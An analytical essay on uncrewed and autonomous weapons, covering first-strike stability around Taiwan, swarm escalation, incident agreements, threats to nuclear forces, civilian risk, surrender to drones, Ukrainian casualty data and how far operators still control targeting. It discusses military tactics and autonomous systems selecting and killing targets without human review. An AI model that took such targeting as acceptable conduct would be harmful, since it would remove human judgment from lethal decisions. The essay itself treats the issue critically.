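China has not published a plan to invade Taiwan, so accounts of an uncrewed first wave are based on its equipment and exercises. It has converted retired J-6 fighters, a 1950s design, into drones, and displayed one at an air show in September 2025. Western analysts expect these drones to fly ahead of crewed aircraft to make Taiwan use up its air-defense missiles and reveal its radar positions. Chinese state television has also shown four-legged robots moving up a beach ahead of infantry in a landing drill.

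This equipment would mainly reduce what China would lose by attacking. Old jets flown as decoys do little to protect China against a surprise attack, and the robots on the beach do nothing. In the model, reducing that loss lowered the threshold from 40 percent to 20 percent. But China's leaders would probably decide to invade mainly because of what they wanted from Taiwan, and much less out of fear of an imminent Taiwanese attack.

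The United States plans to use drones to delay a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In June 2024, Admiral Samuel Paparo, who commands US forces in the Pacific, told a Washington Post columnist that he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape". Thousands of uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft would attack the Chinese fleet as it set out. Paparo hoped this would hold China up for a month while other American forces got ready. The Pentagon's Replicator program was supposed to supply thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025 but had reportedly delivered only hundreds by then.

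Short-range drones that attack ships in the Taiwan Strait would increase China's losses in an invasion without threatening its missile forces, so they should make both sides less inclined to strike first. This effect depends on where the drones are kept. If the United States keeps them in a few warehouses in Guam and Japan, China can aim its first missiles at the warehouses, and American commanders will want to use the drones before they lose them. Drones stored at hundreds of sites on Taiwan would be harder to destroy and closer to the invasion fleet.

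The defenders also have to decide when to launch. China regularly holds large exercises around Taiwan, and an invasion could look like another exercise at first. A ship traveling at 20 knots crosses the narrowest part of the strait, about 130 kilometers, in three and a half hours. A commander who launches too early may start a war over an exercise, but waiting too long may allow soldiers to reach the beach. Drones that can survive a first attack make waiting less dangerous.

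Sacks (2023), in *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, considers taking the decision away from the commander. In his example, a country sets up a naval blockade of autonomous weapons that will attack any foreign vessel within a fixed distance, and warns its enemy. If the weapons work predictably and the enemy believes the warning, the blockade is a tripwire. Sacks thinks this is the most stable arrangement because both sides know exactly what will start the fighting.

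It is difficult to convince an enemy that the weapons enforcing a blockade will fire without a human order. According to CNAS, an outsider can't readily check whether a machine is under remote control or acting autonomously. An enemy who suspects a bluff may sail into the blockade to find out. Secrecy makes this worse, and Sacks notes that both the United States and China keep their autonomous weapons secret. Weapons set to fire automatically would also fire on a vessel that crossed the line by accident.

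### When automated forces meet

Machines on both sides could start fighting before anyone had decided on war. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, imagine a severe crisis in which two rivals have placed swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other. Each swarm has to react to signs of an attack within a fraction of a second, because the side that hesitates may lose its weapons. One swarm's software might mistake a glint of sunlight for a rocket flame and open fire. The other swarm, now actually under attack, would fire back.

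Neither side could test for this beforehand, since rival armed forces do not test their software together. Altmann and Sauer compare the danger to accidents in commerce. In 2011 two booksellers' pricing programs pushed an out-of-print biology textbook to $23.7 million on Amazon. One program set its price slightly below the other's, while the second set its price about 27 percent above the first's. Each rule was harmless by itself, but together they raised the price by about 27 percent each round, enough to take a $100 book past $20 million in 52 rounds.

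Automated trading played an essential part in the "flash crash" on the New York Stock Exchange in May 2010, which did damage until automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. A stock exchange can impose circuit breakers on everyone who trades there, but no authority can impose them on two hostile armed forces.

People have stopped escalation in the past. During the Cold War, both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack. Officers had between ten minutes and several hours to check these warnings, and decided they were false. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, similarly think that having hours to decide helped keep Cold War proxy wars from turning into direct wars between the great powers.

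Schelling had already described how such a system could become more dangerous even if everyone in it was rational. A warning crew may mistake a seagull for a bomber or dismiss a real bomber as a seagull, and guarding against one error makes the other more likely. A government that feels threatened tells its crews to act on weaker evidence. This makes an accidental attack more likely, so its rival has good reason to do the same.

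Suppose each side's software raises a false alarm once in 1,000 days on average. Two swarms that face each other for 60 days then have about an 11 percent chance of at least one false alarm. If people had time to check the alarms and caught nine out of ten false ones, the chance that one got through would be a little over 1 percent. In a crisis, governments may make their software more sensitive and give people less time to check its alarms, and both changes increase the chance that a false alarm gets through.

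Two swarms can fight without starting a war. If their software is allowed to fire only at other drones, they can destroy each other without killing anyone, and leaders then have time to decide what to do. The danger is much greater if the software is also allowed to attack crewed ships or the bases the enemy's drones came from. Altmann and Sauer are right that leaders could lose control of the first exchange, but the consequences depend largely on the targeting rules those leaders set beforehand. They add that a swarm attack would not set off this chain of reactions if the victim had no swarm to respond with.

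Some evidence suggests that AI does not always make crises more dangerous. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes games in 2023 in which 29 players, each with at least ten years of national security experience, managed a crisis between two fictional nuclear powers. One group knew how much AI the rival used, and the other did not. The groups' choices in the initial crisis did not differ significantly overall, and neither did their estimates of the nuclear risk.

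The players' responses began to differ after the rival launched widespread conventional strikes. Those who knew about the rival's AI tended to choose limited strikes in return, while those who did not know hit back harder, though without nuclear weapons. The games support Sacks's worry about secrecy. They are less informative about Altmann and Sauer's, because people made every decision and the organizers had scripted the rival's moves. RAND's 2020 wargame, in which the speed of autonomous systems led to unintended escalation, is more relevant to that danger.

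### Rules for avoiding incidents

Governments could make accidental clashes less likely without banning any weapons. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement on how their ships and aircraft should behave near each other. Collisions and near-collisions became rarer and less serious, though Soviet warships still deliberately bumped American ships in the 1980s. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modeled on this one. Countries would also share information about the autonomous systems they deploy.

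Some existing rules require lookouts, which an uncrewed vessel can't have, and others cover only crewed ships. CNAS recommends amending the agreements between the United States and China so that uncrewed systems have standard signals, radio frequencies on which crewed ships can reach their operators, and a way to show that their operators have lost control. Neither side would blind the other's navigation sensors or put nuclear weapons on uncrewed craft. The two countries could also agree on areas closed to armed uncrewed systems.

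CNAS favors rules that each side can check by watching, such as rules on where a machine goes, how it moves and what lights it shows. This is a strong argument for keeping armed swarms apart, because both governments can see a violation on radar and neither has to reveal its software. A drone flying at 200 kilometers an hour would also need 15 minutes to cross a 50-kilometer gap, about as long as officers had to check some missile warnings during the Cold War. Missiles would cross it much faster, so the rule would have to cover them too.

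Altmann and Sauer consider a stricter agreement that would limit or prevent encounters between swarms and forbid autonomous attacks on nuclear weapons. They doubt that any country with such weapons would accept the loss of military capability, and they prefer a general ban.

China may not accept even modest rules. It has often rebuffed American attempts to restore military communication links, apparently because it treats the links as a reward for good behavior. CNAS and the Hoover Institution tested proposed rules in a tabletop exercise about a crisis in the South China Sea, with large uncrewed forces on both sides. Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon* reports that the participants thought the United States and its allies should adopt the rules even if China refused. The rules would restrict them little, since they would probably program their machines to behave that way anyway,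 and there would be fewer accidents if only one side's machines were unpredictable.

In Schelling's terms, such rules reduce *p*, the probability each side assigns to an attack it does not want to provoke. They don't change *a* and *b*, and they can't stop a government that intends to attack. India and China had several agreements to limit forces on their border, and soldiers still killed each other there in 2020. But they fought with fists and clubs instead of guns, so the agreements may have saved lives.

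Schelling concluded that a country may gain by improving its enemy's defenses. He compared the two sides to business partners who distrust each other and each keep a padlock on their shared vault. If one can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one, because otherwise they can't do business. By the same logic, the United States might be safer if China had better radar for telling a stray drone from an attack, though Congress is very unlikely to pay for it.

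### Finding and destroying nuclear weapons

The worst case of a first-strike advantage would be a chance to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before it could use them. Schelling thought weapons that could hit missiles and bombers were more dangerous to peace than weapons that could hit only cities, because only the first kind gives a side an advantage in shooting first. Uncrewed systems are a concern because they might find targets that have so far been hard to find.

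Bombers are the easiest nuclear forces to attack, as Ukraine showed. But Russia's bombers carry only 586 of its about 2,832 strategic warheads, so losing every bomber would still leave about 79 percent of the warheads. Most of the rest are on land-based missiles and submarines, which trucks full of small drones could not have destroyed. Starchak (2025), writing for Carnegie Politika, warned that other countries may be unsure how Russia's nuclear forces will develop after the raid, because arms-control mechanisms no longer work.

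Mobile missile launchers hide by moving. Drones could watch them for long periods, and software could combine the images with other intelligence almost in real time. But *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* points out that locating a launcher is not enough to destroy it, because it can drive away before a missile arrives. A launcher moving at 40 kilometers an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometers after half an hour, an area of up to about 1,250 square kilometers. An armed drone already overhead would remove most of that delay, but it would have to survive over enemy territory, and the attacker would need one near every launcher at the same moment.

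Even a very high success rate might not be enough to disarm an opponent. If an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each of 50 launchers, and the chances are independent, it has only about an 8 percent chance of destroying them all. On average, two or three would survive, each perhaps able to destroy a city. Against ten launchers, the chance of destroying them all is about 60 percent. Better drones therefore threaten small arsenals much more than large ones.

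Submarines are even harder to track. An attacker could place sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, and send underwater drones to follow the submarines that passed. But small underwater drones have little power, and radio hardly works under water, so they would struggle to follow a submarine for long or report where it was. Covering even the known passages would take a great many sensors.

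Altmann and Sauer argue that small-drone attacks on nuclear forces could be destabilizing even if they would probably fail. The drones might damage the antennas, sensors or air intakes on which those forces depend, and a government that thinks this is possible will be more nervous in a crisis. Ukraine struck Russian early-warning radars in May 2024, and a Russian deputy foreign minister threatened an "asymmetrical" response. A country that has lost some of its radars is more likely to misread what the others pick up.

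Countries with small or vulnerable arsenals may respond by automating them. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that North Korea, and perhaps Pakistan, would be more tempted to do this than countries confident that their weapons would survive. Automation might reassure such a government that it could still retaliate, but it would leave less time for someone to notice a false alarm.

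## The risk to civilians and surrendering soldiers

Robots can keep an attacker's soldiers out of danger without making the attack safer for anyone else. Risk transfer occurs when an army protects its own soldiers in a way that puts other people, usually civilians, in more danger.

The standard example is NATO's air war against Yugoslavia in 1999. For part of the campaign, pilots stayed above 15,000 feet, where most Serbian air defenses could not reach them, and none died in combat. On April 14, NATO pilots mistook a column of refugees in Kosovo for a military convoy and attacked it, killing about 75 people. Flying lower might have helped the pilots recognize the refugees' tractors, but it would also have exposed the pilots to missiles.

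In *Arguments against Drone Warfare* (2016), the philosopher van der Linden argues that remote-control killing tends to put troop protection above civilian safety and places most of the burden of war on the other side. An enemy who cannot find soldiers to shoot at might also attack civilians, as Gartzke predicts.

### How much risk soldiers must accept

In 2005 Asa Kasher, an Israeli philosopher, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, argued that a state fighting terrorists should put its own soldiers' safety ahead of that of civilians in territory it does not control. They reasoned that a soldier is a citizen in uniform, often a conscript, and that a state needs a very good reason to risk a citizen's life. In their view, the state has less responsibility for people under someone else's control, and terrorists who fight from among those people bear much of the blame for the danger to them.

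The philosophers Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in the New York Review of Books in 2009. They imagined that the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah had seized Manara, an Israeli kibbutz near the border. In one version, the civilians caught there are Israelis. In others they are foreigners, or Lebanese villagers whom Hezbollah has brought in. Margalit and Walzer held that Israeli soldiers must take the same care in every version.

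The example is persuasive because only the civilians' identity changes, while the soldiers face the same gunmen in the same buildings. But it doesn't show how much risk a commander should accept. An army could treat all civilians alike by taking great care with everyone or by taking very little.

### Simpson and Müller's test

Simpson and Müller also reject putting soldiers first, and they set a more definite condition, that robots must make civilians safer. This condition is meant to answer the objection that those civilians never agreed to the risk from robots. They compare the civilians to Rats, Badgers and Moles in a world like *The Wind in the Willows* where only Toads own cars.

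They extend an example from the philosopher James Lenman to work out when such a risk is unfair. In the example, twenty million people each face a 1 in 500,000 risk of death, and a government can choose between policies that change that risk.

| Policy | Risk to each person | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 1 in 500,000 for everyone | 40 |
| E | 1 in 1 million for everyone | 20 |
| F | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for the other million | 11 |
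| G | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for the other 10 million | 10 |

Policy F saves more lives than E, but it does so by making a million people five times more likely to die. Policy G is also unequal, but it makes everyone safer than if the government did nothing. Simpson and Müller think robots can be like policy G. In their comparison, the risk to the attacker's soldiers disappears, while the risk to the enemy's civilians falls but does not disappear.

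Under their test, an army may use robots only if including them in the attacking force makes a civilian's risk of unjust death lower than it would be with an all-human force, and as low as technologically feasible. If each civilian would face a 4 percent risk from infantry and a 3 percent risk from a robot, the robot meets the first condition. It still fails the second if engineers could have built one that reduced the risk to 1 percent.

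This is a demanding standard. A robot that saved 50 soldiers but raised each civilian's risk from 2 percent to 2.1 percent would fail it, although Kasher and Yadlin might accept the robot's use. The standard also applies to remotely controlled weapons, which can shift risk in the same way.

If an army usually flattens a town with artillery before its infantry goes in, *r1* is very high, and even a careless robot force could improve on it. A better baseline would be infantry who obey the law and take reasonable care.

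### An empty trench and an inhabited town

If robots attack a trench in open fields, with no civilians for several kilometers around, *r1* and *r2* are both practically zero. The robots would fail a literal reading of the test, because *r2* has to be lower than *r1*, but the test is obviously meant to require only that they not make civilians less safe. Simpson and Müller expect robots to pass most easily underwater, in space, in air-to-air combat and in nearly uninhabited country.

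Even a trench with no civilians in it is difficult for a robot, because the soldiers there may try to surrender. Simpson and Müller state their test in terms of non-combatants, but the same reasoning should cover a soldier who has surrendered, since he is no longer a legitimate target either.

Using robots in a town might reduce total deaths and still be unfair to some residents. Suppose 500 people remain, of whom 400 stay in cellars and 100 have to go out for water. An infantry assault exposes each of them to a 2 percent risk of death, so it kills ten people on average. With robots, the risk is 0.5 percent in the cellars but 4 percent outdoors. The expected number of deaths falls to six, but the people fetching water are twice as likely to die as in an infantry assault. For them, using robots is like policy F and should fail the test.

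The test also assumes that the attack would happen with or without robots. If the commander would have left the town alone rather than send infantry, using robots exposes residents to an attack they would otherwise have escaped, even if it is somewhat safer for them than an infantry assault.

Simpson and Müller suggest that robots could distinguish tanks and artillery from ordinary vehicles by their heat and shape, and could recognize pickup trucks carrying heavy machine guns. That would help in some places, but in Ukraine, soldiers on both sides sometimes travel in ordinary cars. A robot that attacked only recognizable military vehicles would miss these soldiers, while allowing it to attack cars would endanger civilian drivers and passengers.

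### The legal duties in a first wave

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, sets out most of the relevant rules. Russia and Ukraine have joined it. The United States has not, but it accepts many of the same duties.

Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and, if in doubt, treat a person as a civilian. Telling them apart is hardest at first contact, when an attacker knows least about who is in a building. A person running between houses might be a soldier changing position or a resident looking for shelter.

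An attack is also unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete military advantage. Sending robots instead of soldiers can change this calculation. Suppose a machine gun in an apartment building would kill ten infantrymen crossing the street, and destroying the gun would probably kill four residents. An officer might argue that saving ten soldiers justifies the strike, though lawyers disagree about how much soldiers' safety should count. That argument would be much weaker if only two robots had to cross.

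Commanders must take feasible precautions, such as checking targets, choosing less harmful weapons and canceling an attack if the target turns out to be civilian. They still have this duty when they are keeping their own forces safe. A committee that reviewed the 1999 air campaign for the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal found nothing inherently unlawful about flying beyond the reach of air defenses, but said commanders still had to take practicable steps to tell military targets from civilians.

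Nobody may attack a soldier who clearly shows an intention to surrender, or one too badly wounded to fight, as long as he does nothing hostile and does not try to escape. A robot at the front of an assault will meet such people before any infantryman does. An injured man lying still may look much like one waiting in ambush, especially on a thermal camera at night.

*Pandora's Box* (Shay, 2010), an American officer's case against armed ground robots in Iraq and Afghanistan, argues that they would make violations of the laws of war more likely. American soldiers learn that they must disarm enemies who surrender, and collect and care for the wounded. An armed ground robot can hold fire, but it cannot search a prisoner or stop someone from bleeding.

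### More time to check

Risk transfer is only one possible result of removing soldiers. An operator in no danger can also wait, and the law may require the stricter standard that Kahn's objection suggested. States generally understand "feasible" precautions as those that are practically possible in the circumstances, taking military and humanitarian considerations into account. A check that may not be feasible for a soldier, because it would probably get him killed, may be feasible for someone watching a screen.

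Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a man in a doorway is a civilian. Waiting ten seconds would show whether he is, but there is a 20 percent chance that he would shoot first and hit his target. A soldier would have to weigh that risk to himself against the risk of killing a civilian. Kasher and Yadlin would be more willing to let the soldier fire than Margalit and Walzer would.

If a $20,000 robot is in the doorway instead, waiting costs $4,000 on average. Firing at once to save that amount would mean valuing a civilian's life at $40,000. Kasher and Yadlin put soldiers ahead of foreign civilians, but their argument gives no reason to put equipment ahead of those civilians. In this situation, using a robot largely settles the philosophers' dispute, because both sides should tell the operator to wait.

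Gross (2016), in *The New Way of War*, asks whether armies may even have a duty to use drones, on the grounds that drones can reduce the risk to enemy civilians as well as to the armies' own soldiers. An army that claims this benefit could hardly refuse to use the extra time that drones give it.

However, waiting can endanger soldiers near the robot. Infantry may be lying in the open behind it, and the figure in the doorway may be calling in artillery on them. Shay pointed out that operators in towns had to stay within a few dozen yards of their robots because concrete and steel weakened the radio signal. Better links have since let some Ukrainian operators work from command centers, but others remain close to the fighting.

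Checking targets also takes people. By one account that Gross cites, a Predator or Reaper needs about 30 people to operate it and another 80 to analyze what it collects. Small attack drones have far fewer staff, and their batteries last about an hour at most. An army that buys thousands of cheap drones may therefore protect its soldiers without gaining much of the time and attention that could protect civilians.

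### Surrendering to a machine

Soldiers have surrendered to uncrewed aircraft since at least 1991, when Iraqi troops on Faylaka Island waved white flags at an American drone that was spotting targets for a battleship. It has been less clear whether an attacker has to accept such a surrender. In Iraq in 2007, an American helicopter crew reported that two men wanted to give themselves up. A military lawyer advised that the men could not surrender to an aircraft, and the crew killed them.

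That advice is hard to reconcile with Additional Protocol I, which makes no exception for aircraft. The United States holds that a surrender counts only if the other side can feasibly accept it. But under the protocol, troops who capture someone in unusual conditions and cannot take him away must release him. An attacker with nobody nearby to take prisoners therefore has an alternative to killing people who surrender.

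Ukraine has tried to make surrendering to drones practical. In late 2022 it published instructions telling Russian soldiers how to show a drone that they were giving up and follow it to Ukrainian lines. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier named Ruslan Anitin pleaded for his life by gesturing to a drone above his trench. The Ukrainian operators stopped attacking him and dropped a note telling him to follow the drone. The Wall Street Journal interviewed him in captivity, so the Ukrainian army is not the only source for this case.

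The best-known surrender to a ground robot took place in the Kharkiv region in 2025. That July, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade announced that it had taken a Russian position and captured soldiers using only aerial drones and ground robots. According to the brigade, one robot carrying explosives had blown up at the Russians' dugout. When another approached, the survivors held out a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender. Drones then guided them to Ukrainian lines, where soldiers took them prisoner.

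The story came from the brigade, which also released footage, and news organizations mostly repeated its account. No independent body appears to have confirmed exactly what happened or the brigade's claim that this was the first capture of its kind. The capture shows that the method can work, but not how many others tried to surrender and failed, since an army is unlikely to publicize those cases.

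In the brigade's account, people made every important decision. They noticed the cardboard, believed it and stopped the robot from exploding. They also had to keep the other drones from attacking the men during the walk and arrange for soldiers to meet them. A robot programmed only to reach the dugout and detonate would have killed the men.

Engineers could probably program a robot to read a cardboard sign and stop, but judging whether soldiers are really surrendering is harder. One man may hold up a sign while another reaches for a rifle, or a wounded soldier may be unable to raise his hands. If a robot stopped for every sign, defenders could use signs to halt an attack. McMahan raised the same problem about weapons that detect uniforms.

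A robot with a person watching through it may accept surrenders more safely than infantry can. Soldiers approaching a dugout have to fear a hidden grenade, while an operator who believes a false surrender may lose only the machine. The type of machine still matters. A slow ground vehicle can stop outside a trench and wait, but an attack drone flying at 100 kilometers an hour covers its last 100 meters in less than four seconds. That leaves very little time for a soldier to surrender and for the operator to notice.

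### Civilian casualties from short-range drones

The best independent figures on civilian casualties come from UN monitors in Ukraine, who verify each case. They count casualties from short-range drones, which people usually steer by live video, separately from those caused by the larger drones that fly hundreds of kilometers to bomb cities.

| Period | Civilians killed by short-range drones | Civilians injured |
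|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 226 | 1,528 |
| 2025 | 577 | 3,288 |
| May 2026 | 64 | 539 |
| June 2026 | 89 | 588 |
| October 2026 | 68 | 380 |

Casualties more than doubled in 2025, according to annual figures from UN Ukraine. UN Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — May 2026* (2026) provides the May figures. June was the worst month for these drones up to that point, according to UN News' *'Hunted' by drones* (2026). The true numbers are probably higher, because monitors cannot reach many of the places where people die.

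*Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict — October 2026* (2026), from the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine, attributes 19 percent of that month's civilian casualties to short-range drones and 55 percent to long-range missiles and drones. Glide bombs, which aircraft release from a distance, caused 18 percent but killed more people than short-range drones did, 92 in all. Casualties in the Kherson region fell, perhaps partly because of a temporary local ceasefire, so the lower drone total is not good evidence that operators had become more careful.

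These totals are not enough to determine whether drones pass Simpson and Müller's test, because nobody knows how many civilians would have died if the same armies had fought without them. Some drones may have replaced artillery shells that would have killed more people. But drones have also brought new places under attack. *Deadly Drones* (2025), a bulletin by the UN monitors, reports that the drones' reach grew in about a year from around 10 kilometers beyond the front line to as much as 30.

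It is also unclear how often a drone attack harms a civilian. In August 2024 the governor of the Kherson region counted about 3,300 drone attacks over 30 days, which killed seven people and injured 112. That is roughly one casualty for every 28 attacks, but his figure does not separate attacks on soldiers from attacks on civilians.

Many of these drones were patrolling a fairly static front and attacking whatever moved. Most were not leading assaults, so the figures are only indirect evidence of what would happen if robots led an attack on a town.

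### Machines, operators or policy

Inaccurate drones are unlikely to explain most of these casualties. The monitors examined 3,030 casualties up to April 2025 and reviewed more than 100 videos. They found that the drones could hit a particular pedestrian or drop a munition through the roof vent of a moving bus. Van der Linden notes that American drones' precision in hitting targets does not guarantee that the targets are chosen correctly.

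Drone operators probably caused some of the deaths by choosing targets carelessly. About two-thirds of the drone casualties in *Deadly Drones* were men, compared with 50 to 55 percent of casualties from other weapons in the Kherson region. The monitors suggest that operators may have assumed men were soldiers. Men may also have spent more time outdoors, where operators could see them, though the monitors do not test that explanation.

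There is strong evidence of deliberate attacks on civilians in Kherson. *They are hunting us* (2025), a report by the Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine, draws on interviews with 91 people and over 300 videos, 124 of which investigators matched to specific locations. The videos showed Russian operators following and then attacking people who were visibly civilians. Telegram channels linked to the military units posted the footage with warnings that any vehicle in a "red zone" was a target. The commission concluded that Russian forces had committed murder as a crime against humanity and had acted mainly to spread terror.

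*Deadly Drones* describes a 68-year-old man who was driving home with his wife after buying vegetables when he noticed a drone following them. He got out, pulled at his gray hair to show his age and put his hands up. The operator dropped a munition on him. The same gesture might have saved a soldier near Bakhmut, but it works only if the operator is willing to spare the person making it.

In September 2025 the commission reported similar attacks along more than 300 kilometers of the Dnipro River (UN Ukraine, *UN Commission says Russian drones target civilians and destroy infrastructure*, 2025). Attacks over such a long stretch are harder to blame on a single unit. However, the evidence does not show what share of all drone casualties in Ukraine was deliberate, because attackers chose which videos to post and many deaths left no public footage.

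Short-range drones have also killed civilians in Russian-occupied territory. By April 2025 the monitors had verified 61 killed and 282 injured there, about 11 percent of the total. They found attacks on buses, private cars and ambulances. The commission could not corroborate Russian allegations of Ukrainian attacks on civilians in Kherson. Russia did not cooperate with it, and footage from Ukrainian drones was not public.

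The operators in Kherson had many of the advantages that supporters of robots expect to encourage restraint. They were across a river from their victims, had live video, and often followed people before attacking. They were still at some risk from Ukrainian forces, but they did not need to fire first to protect themselves from a cyclist. Keeping operators safe lets them wait, but whether they do depends on their orders and their willingness to obey the law.

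The American drone campaign in Pakistan also suggests that civilian deaths depend heavily on how an army uses its drones. Using the lowest estimates, van der Linden calculates that civilians made up about 22 percent of the dead in 2009 and 7 percent in 2012. He takes the decline as a sign that operators had not taken enough care at first. The estimates are uncertain, and better intelligence or different targets may also have helped, but the decline was large and the basic kind of weapon stayed the same.

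*Deadly Drones* recommends that armies systematically review drone attacks, change their tactics if they find violations, and prosecute the commanders as well as the operators responsible. Most short-range drones already send back live video. An army that saved the footage could review many of these attacks far more easily than artillery strikes.

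## Whether human control survives an actual assault

An army that sends remotely controlled robots ahead keeps people in charge only while the radio links hold and the operators can keep up. Defenders have strong reason to jam the links once they see an attack coming. Operators are under pressure to act quickly, because the machines need to arrive together so that defenders can't destroy them one at a time, and an operator who hesitates may lose the machine.

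### Jamming, numbers and speed

CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* identifies the link to the operator, which it calls a "tether", as the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. Jamming, hills or distance can cut the link, leaving most machines useless. War Room (2025), the US Army War College's online journal, reports that both sides in Ukraine turned to fiber-optic cables, which connect drones to their operators without radio. A cable keeps the operator in full control, so jamming does not by itself force an army to leave decisions to software. But cables can snag or break, and countermeasures were already in development.

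The other solution is onboard software that takes over near the end of the flight. At first it only has to keep the drone heading for a target the operator has picked. If the enemy jams the link farther out, the target may have moved by the time the drone arrives, and the software has to find it again. Software that can find one particular tank in a landscape can probably find other tanks too. Settings and orders then largely determine whether it may attack them.

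A shortage of people has the same effect. CSIS counts three to six people behind each strike by a typical small attack drone, including a pilot and a commander who decides whether to attack. At that rate, 100 simultaneous strikes would take 300 to 600 people. Software can also reduce the number of drones needed per target. Breaking Defense's *Trained on classified battlefield data, AI multiplies effectiveness of Ukraine’s drones* (2025) quotes Kateryna Bondar, a CSIS researcher, who found that drones with AI guidance often needed only one or two attempts per target instead of eight or nine. With fewer drones to fly per target, an army could give each one more attention, but it will be tempted to attack more targets instead.

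Computers can also find targets faster than people can consider them. Ukraine's Avengers software can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, according to The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication. That is about one every 50 seconds. *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that selects targets and directs weapons at them without an operator should itself count as an autonomous weapon. This is sensible because a pilot who flies a drone to a target that a computer picked does not necessarily control the choice of target.

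Faster combat leaves operators with less to do. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* (2026) describes a Ukrainian interceptor that shot down a Russian attack drone with 95 percent of the process automated, leaving the operator one click. That is a minor concern when the target is another drone, but when the target is a person, the click is a real decision only if the operator has time to check the target first. In *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones*, McAuliffe (2026) worries that battlefield incentives "will completely push aside human targeting".

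### Ten operators and 100 drones

Suppose ten operators supervise 100 drones that all reach their targets within five minutes. The software proposes a target for each drone, and an operator has to approve or reject it. Each operator has ten decisions to make in five minutes, or 30 seconds for each.

| Question | Can an operator answer it in 30 seconds? |
|---|---|
| Is the target inside the approved area? | Yes, if the map and the drone's position are accurate |
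| Is it the kind of target the commander approved? | Usually, if the picture is clear |
| Is anyone in plain view a child, or holding up their hands? | Usually |
| Is a friendly unit nearby? | Only if its reported position is up to date |
| Who is inside the building? | No |
| Is a man lying still wounded, or waiting in ambush? | Rarely |
| Would the expected civilian harm be excessive? | Only in obvious cases |

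Thirty seconds is also only an average. Suppose seven of an operator's decisions take 20 seconds each, but three involve a building or a possible surrender and take 90 seconds each. Together they take 410 seconds, 110 more than the operator has. If all ten drones arrive during the last two minutes, the operator has an average of 12 seconds per decision.

When an operator cannot review every drone's target in time, human control depends heavily on what the remaining drones do by default. If they break off unless someone approves the target, some drones are wasted. If they attack unless someone objects, they will strike some targets that nobody has reviewed. These are likely to be the hardest cases, because an operator in a hurry will deal with the easy ones first.

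A commander can give operators more time for each decision. Spreading the arrivals over 25 minutes would allow 150 seconds per decision, but the defenders would face four drones a minute instead of 20. Using 50 operators would allow the same time without slowing the attack. Neither change would help with jamming. If the enemy cuts the links to 20 drones, the operators have slightly more time for the other 80, but nobody can see what those 20 are about to hit.

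### What the software decides in Ukraine

Most of the targeting software that Ukraine and Russia use follows a target that a person has already chosen. UNITED24 Media reports that Ukrainian drones can lock onto a vehicle or a person in the last several hundred meters and continue the attack despite jamming. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot describes hitting what looked like a Russian tank 20 kilometers away, which he says would have been impossible without this help. A person still decided to attack. The KSE Institute (March 2026), a Ukrainian research organization, described AI in the country's weapons as "still mainly human-in-the-loop".

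The software has not always worked well even in this limited role. One Ukrainian pilot told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and had trouble with vehicles moving over uneven ground.

Some systems are harder to classify. Ukraine's defense ministry says operators fly certain long-range drones to a designated area, where onboard computers take over navigation and targeting (Euromaidan Press, 2026). Such a drone is an autonomous weapon if the operator has picked only the area, but if the operator has already picked a particular target, the software is only following it.

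A few reports also describe software choosing the target. The earliest concerns a Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar, which Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) dates to around mid-2024. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that ten small drones flew to the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered. Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, whose company makes drones, said that nobody could see the drones' video. "Everything it sees will be killed," he said, as quoted by Tom's Hardware.

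Piloted drones later found two dead Russian soldiers, and the testers concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them. The Ukrainian site InternetUA notes that it is unclear how well these drones chose targets compared with human pilots. The account also depends on a manufacturer's claims. A Ukrainian commander said that his own pilots used only semi-autonomous systems and that people always made the key decisions.

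Russia seems to have gone further. Bondar (2026) concludes in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russia has "likely fielded" a fully autonomous drone, the V2U. Ukrainian specialists who examined intercepted V2Us found powerful onboard computers but none of the communication parts an operator would need. The drones also appeared to pick their own targets and use visual markings to coordinate with one another.

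*Defining Autonomy*, which Bondar co-wrote later in 2026, says that no one has fielded "true end-to-end edge autonomy" and that Russia has come closest. The two statements can be reconciled, because a drone can choose whom to kill and still fall well short of end-to-end autonomy. That term means that a machine receives only a goal and works out everything else, including its route and how to strike.

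In the best-documented case, a Russian Molniya drone exploded near a gas station in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine, on July 6, 2026, killing three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the New York Times's investigation. An operator apparently programmed the drone to fly to the gas station, where its software was to pick the final target. It flew in a group of about six drones that sent no radio signals. Ukrainian experts said its onboard computer held pictures of the terrain and code showing what kinds of objects the drone could recognize.

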